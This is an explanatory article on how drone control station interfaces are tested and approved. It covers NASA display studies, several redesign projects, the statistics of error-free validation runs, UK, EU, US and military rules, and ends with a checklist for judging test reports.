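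Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2017) added to NASA's evidence in *An Investigation of Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System*, testing four displays for the Federal Aviation Administration with 32 participants and more than 1,000 encounters.

NASA's pilots met six to eight aircraft on each mission in round three. So many encounters in a short time are a strength but also a weakness, because the pilots can hardly have been surprised by the next one. A follow-up study, *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display* (Williams, 2019), tested whether it mattered if the alerts were outside pilots' main field of view. Its 32 instrument-rated pilots flew in conditions where an encounter would be relatively unexpected.

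The choice between suggestive and more directive guidance is still open. Tanevska, Kroon and Castellano (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, showed nine professional drone pilots videos of a system that displays coloured bands and a newer one that recommends a route. The pilots' feedback may help to improve both systems, but it doesn't show which would keep a drone further from other aircraft.

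### Programmes that mostly collected opinions

Most published redesigns of drone control stations are based on much less evidence than NASA's traffic displays. MPATH began with feedback from an earlier study, in which operators found shortcomings in an existing open-source program. NASA modified a program of the same kind and tested the result with six operators in simulation and seven on real flights.

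The operators rated MPATH highly for usability, but scored it below the midpoint for the clarity of its messages and for how well its error messages explained what to do. Politowicz and colleagues turned the comments into eight design recommendations, such as showing where the automation intends to go. They did not put the old program and the new one through the same test, so nobody can tell how much the redesign helped. The test also missed one of the main improvements, the coloured bands MPATH could draw around the drone, because the aircraft were not set up to send the data. Participants asked for this feature even though MPATH already had it.

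The US Army's project began because its control station for the Shadow and Gray Eagle drones had more than 1,200 screens and controls. *Next Generation Universal Ground Control System HMI Design* (Anderson, Efaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how a team at the West Point military academy interviewed Army drone operators, held design sessions, and made four mock-ups with an image editor and PowerPoint. Five Army operators and five cadets then filled in a questionnaire about each mock-up.

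The cadets preferred all four designs more strongly than the operators did. This might be because younger people are more comfortable with new technology, but Anderson and colleagues also suggest that the cadets didn't fully understand how complex the missions are. The participants didn't fly anything, even in simulation, so their workload ratings describe how hard they imagined the work would be. The team planned to measure how fast operators could deal with warnings once it had working prototypes.

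The team then combined the most popular features in a fifth design, called the "All Star". A second round of testing could have measured whether this design was an improvement. Instead, the team estimated its score, 81.44, from the earlier results. Good features can interfere with each other when they share a screen, so the estimate still needs to be tested.

Holmqvist and Olsson (2024) designed an interface for the Swedish Sea Rescue Society, which wants to send camera drones ahead of its boats, with one person supervising several drones at once. *UI for Remote Operation of Drones* describes the project. They drew two drafts of the screens, ran a workshop, predicted likely errors, built a detailed prototype and tried it with users. They asked participants quick questions as the number of drones rose, and charted one person's answering times from two drones to seven. Those times give a rough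 idea of how the work grows with the number of drones, but they don't show whether the later draft was better than the earlier one. The project produced nine design considerations, which Holmqvist and Olsson say need further evaluation.

*Efficient Drone Control in Emergency Situations* describes another project for the same society. Potential users tested a mock-up, and participants later used a working interface to control a simulated drone. The society's drones have since flown with that interface, though not in a real emergency. Two rounds of testing are better than one, but a mock-up and a working interface are too different for their results to show how much the design improved.

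None of these programmes, including NASA's, compared repeated rounds of testing and revision with a single design effort. A company could make that comparison by giving two teams the same brief, budget and number of hours. One team would test and revise its interface several times, while the other would put all its effort into one careful design. New operators would then fly the same scenarios with both interfaces. Hardly any company will pay for two control stations just to compare design methods. A cheaper version would be to split one team for a month and have each half design the same feature, such as the handover screen, using a different method.

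## Judging whether the evidence is enough for approval

A team that applies for approval usually has a log of the faults it found and fixed, and the results of a validation test on the finished interface. The log shows that the team looked for faults, but it can't show how many are left, because forty fixes could mean a thorough team, a poor design or both, and each fix changed the interface that earlier operators had used. A validation test with no errors is weak evidence if the team never worked out where operators are likely to go wrong, because fifteen operators can complete easy flights without making a mistake.

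An approval case needs both sets of results, but the team shouldn't treat the participants as a single sample. Some crews flew the power-line handover when station B still sent its own lost-link height to the drone, so their results can't show how crews manage once only the drone stores that height.

### What fifteen clean runs show

Suppose fifteen crews fly the handover scenario on the final version. (Fifteen is the FDA's minimum for each group of medical device users.) None of them makes a critical error, meaning one that could plausibly injure somebody or destroy the drone. That doesn't make the true error rate zero. As in the discovery formula, the chance that all n crews avoid an error with probability p is (1 − p)^n. The highest error rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

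(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For fifteen crews, this gives about 18%.

| Crews tested, with no critical error | Highest true error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Fifteen runs without a critical error are good evidence against a fault that affects half of all crews, but weak evidence against one that affects a tenth. An interface with a 10% error rate would pass this test about one time in five, so the report has to include any earlier failed attempts. A single critical error in the fifteen runs raises the upper limit on the error rate from 18% to 28%.

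Here too, n includes only crews who meet the event for the first time. The result also applies only to that scenario, software and training.

An 18% limit can still mean a lot of crashes. In the stopgap procedure for the handover, the receiver reads the lost-link height aloud. Even if fifteen crews in a row catch the wrong height in the test, as many as 18% of crews might still miss it. One handover in 1,000 precedes a lost link behind the ridge, so as many as one handover in 5,500 could lead to a crash. A company that makes 20 handovers a day could lose a drone about every nine months.

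### What else the case needs

Hardly any drone company can recruit 299 crews, so the rest of the case has to come from something other than operator tests. The best addition is a protection that works regardless of what the crew believes. If the height stored on the drone never changed in 10,000 simulated handovers, the same formula would put the failure rate below 0.03% for the conditions simulated. The test with operators then only has to show that crews can work with the protection, for example by recognising that when the link is down, the screen shows only the last known height.

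For each hazard, the case should give the protection against it, the test of that protection, and the reasons for thinking the simulator was valid for that test. It also needs to list the remaining faults and the team's reason for accepting each one.

Limits on use have to match the tests. If every crew took a three-day course and supervised two drones, the results don't support approval for people who have an hour's training and supervise five. Once the drones are in service, the operating organisation also needs a way to spot confusion that doesn't end in a crash. It could search its flight logs for repeated commands that had no effect, like the two waypoint drags on the power-line flight.

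### The UK's three levels of proof

UK applicants for riskier drone operations must meet the CAA's *OSO 20*, a safety objective that requires them to carry out a human factors evaluation of the interface and show that it is appropriate for the mission. The evidence they need depends on the operation's SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level), a score from 1 to 6 that rises with the risk to people on the ground and in other aircraft.

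| Level | SAIL | Evaluation | The CAA's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 and 3 | Inspection or analysis | May assess the detailed evidence |
| Medium | 4 and 5 | Demonstrations or simulations; the applicant must justify the validity of any simulation | Assesses the evidence |
| High | 6 | As for medium, plus workload in normal and emergency situations, how well and how quickly emergency procedures work, and whether alarms have the right priority | Assesses the evidence and may ask to witness the evaluation |

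At every level, the interface must not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or contribute to errors that could affect safety. The medium level has the same standard as the low level but requires stronger proof that the interface meets it. At the low level, an expert review against a checklist would probably be enough, even though such reviews tend to miss rare sequences of events.

The extra requirements for SAIL 6 cover problems that also occur in much less risky operations. At Nogales, the console used one warning tone for every fault. In its guidance for the high level, the CAA warns that several alarms at once can keep a pilot from working out the right response, and suggests making the less important ones less prominent. A team at a lower level could run the same checks voluntarily, and most would fit into simulator sessions it needs anyway.

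A visitor who watches the tests may notice things the written report leaves out, such as a tester giving hints or a safety pilot taking over early. But one visit covers only a few sessions, and the company chooses the day.

The CAA sets no number of participants or rounds in this objective and no maximum error rate, and it doesn't require the participants to be representative operators. An applicant could conclude that a single demonstration by the company's best pilot meets the medium level, although the CAA could reject that when assessing the evidence. Some flexibility makes sense, since one person with a small survey drone and a control room with a hundred delivery drones need different tests. But the objective leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. A sensible applicant would agree the number of crews, the scenarios and the pass conditions with the CAA before the first session.

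Some drones come with a certificate showing that the design meets the requirements for a given SAIL. The operating organisation still has to show that the interface suits its own operation, but under the CAA's guidance it can do this with a report explaining its choice of drone. Such a report might not have been enough for the Orca, because evidence from the rest of the fleet would have come from crews without a safety pilot.

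### Flight hours instead of an evaluation

Up to SAIL 4, the CAA also accepts flight hours instead of the evaluation. The hours must cover the full range of conditions in the intended operation, and crews must follow the procedures and training described in the application. For SAIL 3, the CAA gives a figure of 3,000 hours.

By the zero-failure formula, 3,000 hours of real flying without a loss of control put the rate below about one per 1,000 hours. That is far more flying than any usability test includes, but it can still fail to reveal an interface fault. Suppose each hour is one power-line trip with one handover, and the lost-link height fault is still there. The dangerous situation would arise about three times. If half of all receivers miss the changed height, there is a 22% chance that the drone gets through all 3,000 hours without hitting the ridge.

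The "RTL" label would pass even more easily. The link would come back after a long outage about 60 times, and most operators would be confused for a minute, then recover and land normally. All those flights would count towards the total. The CAA's guidance describes the flight hours as assurance that the operational procedures are adequate, which is not quite the same as evidence that operators understand the display. A company using this route could make the hours much more informative by logging misunderstandings as well as crashes.

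### The European version

EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the European counterpart. Both regulators use SORA (specific operations risk assessment), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The European text has the same six SAILs and applies the same low, medium and high levels to 17 safety objectives, including the human-machine interface and human error.

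EASA describes these as objectives to meet rather than prescriptive requirements, which helps explain why the UK wording contains no participant numbers. EASA also warns against using the method as a checklist. The overall aim is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Nobody could demonstrate that rate by flying, because it would take about three million hours without a death. The method therefore relies on many separate safeguards and requires evidence about each.

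The applicant collects this evidence in a safety portfolio. If the evidence isn't good enough for the SAIL, EASA says the applicant may need to change the operation, add protections, change the design or provide further analysis. A poor interface result needn't end an application. The power-line company could, for example, ask for approval only on lines with no ridge between them and the launch point, then apply for the others after fixing the handover.

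### The proposed US rule

The United States may rely more on automation and less on pilots. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published a proposed rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the flights and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate.

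According to the trade site DroneXL (2025), a flight coordinator would need five hours' experience on the particular drone model in the past year. An operation might not need a coordinator if the manufacturer's instructions didn't call for one and the FAA approved.

The coordinator would use what the FAA calls simplified user interaction. In a passage DroneXL quotes from the proposal, the FAA rules out designs that rely on manual control through a stick, throttle, pedals or a hobbyist's hand controller. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens only for simple commands, such as changing speed, height or heading.

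The FAA argues that the industry already relies on technology more than on human intervention, partly because a drone has nobody on board who could take control. As automation takes over the pilot's functions, the FAA wants responsibility to move from individuals to organisations. This argument describes where the industry is going more than it shows that manual control is dangerous. Accidents provide some evidence of that danger. A misplaced stick took the drone at Chambers and colleagues' test site to 734 feet, a fault that a drone without a throttle stick can't have. But mode confusion can happen without sticks. The power-line operator was dragging a waypoint on a map, and a "climb" button can also do nothing in the wrong mode.

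Industry groups objected strongly that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA that most BVLOS flights today combine automation with human control. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, opposes removing the remote pilot and calls "flight coordinator" an ambiguous term. A coalition of industry groups wants a separate pathway for low-risk flights under manual control or on simple programmed routes, according to DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025). Pilots using this pathway would need a certificate and ten hours' experience on each model.

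The most specific objection comes from Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots and so has an interest in drones continuing to need them. Another DroneXL article (2025) reports the institute's complaint that the simplified interface would prevent manual control when satellite navigation fails. That is a real problem if the drone has no other way of determining its position. But a joystick might not save the drone, because a pilot several miles away would be flying by a narrow camera view over a delayed link.

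None of these arguments rests on a comparison of the two kinds of interface, which wouldn't be hard to make. One group of crews could use simplified controls and another the same controls plus a joystick. After a long quiet stretch, testers would disable satellite navigation and count how many drones land safely. They would also need runs without failures to see how often the joystick itself causes trouble.

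Industry consensus standards, which are separate from the rule, would largely determine whether manufacturers have to run tests like this. The FAA would accept a drone's airworthiness based on those standards, and the manufacturer would test its own aircraft against them. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from AUVSI, a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, welcomes this approach as faster. But AUVSI also wants the FAA to participate fully in writing the standards, because its involvement has varied in the past. If a standard for control stations requires only a design review, a manufacturer could comply without running any tests with representative operators. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* supports the rule in general but warns against allowing routine flights without enough inspectors and enforcement.

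Operating organisations would have to report losses of control, lost communications and unplanned landings, but an incident in which a flight coordinator misreads the drone for a minute and then recovers might not be reported.

These provisions may still change. The FAA reopened comments in January 2026, but only on right of way and how aircraft make themselves visible to each other electronically. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July and was still there on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

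### Military systems

SORA doesn't cover drones that carry weapons. In the United States, the main policy for weapons with autonomous functions is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. The directive applies to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and to those that engage only targets an operator has selected. It wouldn't cover an unarmed surveillance drone such as the Watchkeeper.

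The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also requires realistic testing, and the weapon must work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For an interface test, that could mean jamming the radio link at the worst moment, as well as cutting it.

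After a software change, the department requires regression tests to check that safety features still work. The tests must also identify any new operating states, which then need further testing, and any changes in how the system moves between states. This requirement is similar to the state table for the Orca, and a similar rule for civil drones might have led testers to find the Orca's faulty filter. But the directive gives no error rate or number of operators, so "readily understand" still needs a definition specific enough that an interface could fail to meet it in a test.

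Two military standards give more detail and apply where a contract specifies them. MIL-STD-1472 contains design criteria for features such as displays, controls, labels and alarms, and an inspector can check many of these criteria without operators. MIL-STD-46855 covers human engineering work, including tests. It requires participants who represent the intended users and wear the clothing and equipment the job calls for, and criteria that define acceptable performance. After a failure, reviewers must determine whether the equipment, the person or a mismatch between them was responsible. These requirements are more demanding than the CAA's wording, and a civil drone company could adopt them without a military contract.

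### Reading a test report

Whichever rule applies, somebody eventually has to read the test report and decide whether to believe it. This checklist is for that reader.

| What to look for | Sign of a weak report |
|---|---|
| The tested version of the software, including any language model, is the version up for approval | "Minor updates" after the last session, with no retest |
| The participants' jobs, experience and training match those of the intended users | "Experienced pilots", company staff, or one total for several different roles |
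| The team set the pass conditions before the first session | Success means that operators "completed the mission" |
| Scenarios come from accidents, state tables and the hazard list, and some follow a long quiet stretch | Every failure was announced, or the same one came up in every run |
| The report accounts for every session, including abandoned runs and failed validation attempts | The number of operators changes from page to page without explanation |
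| Results show what operators believed at each critical moment | One average score, or a usability rating in place of performance |
| Runs that needed a hint or a safety pilot's takeover count as failures | Operators succeeded "with minimal assistance" |
| Each error has an explanation that includes what the screen showed | "Operator error; retrained" |
| New operators tested each important fix, and the team repeated earlier scenarios | Faults marked "closed" on the day somebody changed the code |
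| The report gives the highest error rate that the results allow | "No errors occurred, so the risk has been eliminated" |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A participant may drop out because of illness, or a team may discard a run because the simulator crashed. But the team should state the reason in the report, and readers should be able to check that it would have discarded a successful run for the same reason.

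Missing scenarios are harder to spot than bad results. The National Academies studied how a pilot's inputs and the aircraft's responses can dangerously reinforce each other in crewed aircraft. They recommend investigating every anomalous test result, and they reject "A pilot would never do that" as a reason for leaving out a sequence of commands. A reader can apply this advice by picking one row from the drone's state table, preferably an awkward one, and asking to see the test that covers it.

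A reader with only an hour could ask for the recording of the worst run and compare it with the description in the report. If the recording shows an operator dragging a waypoint for a minute while the drone flies the other way, but the report describes a "brief delay in completing the task", the other descriptions need checking too.
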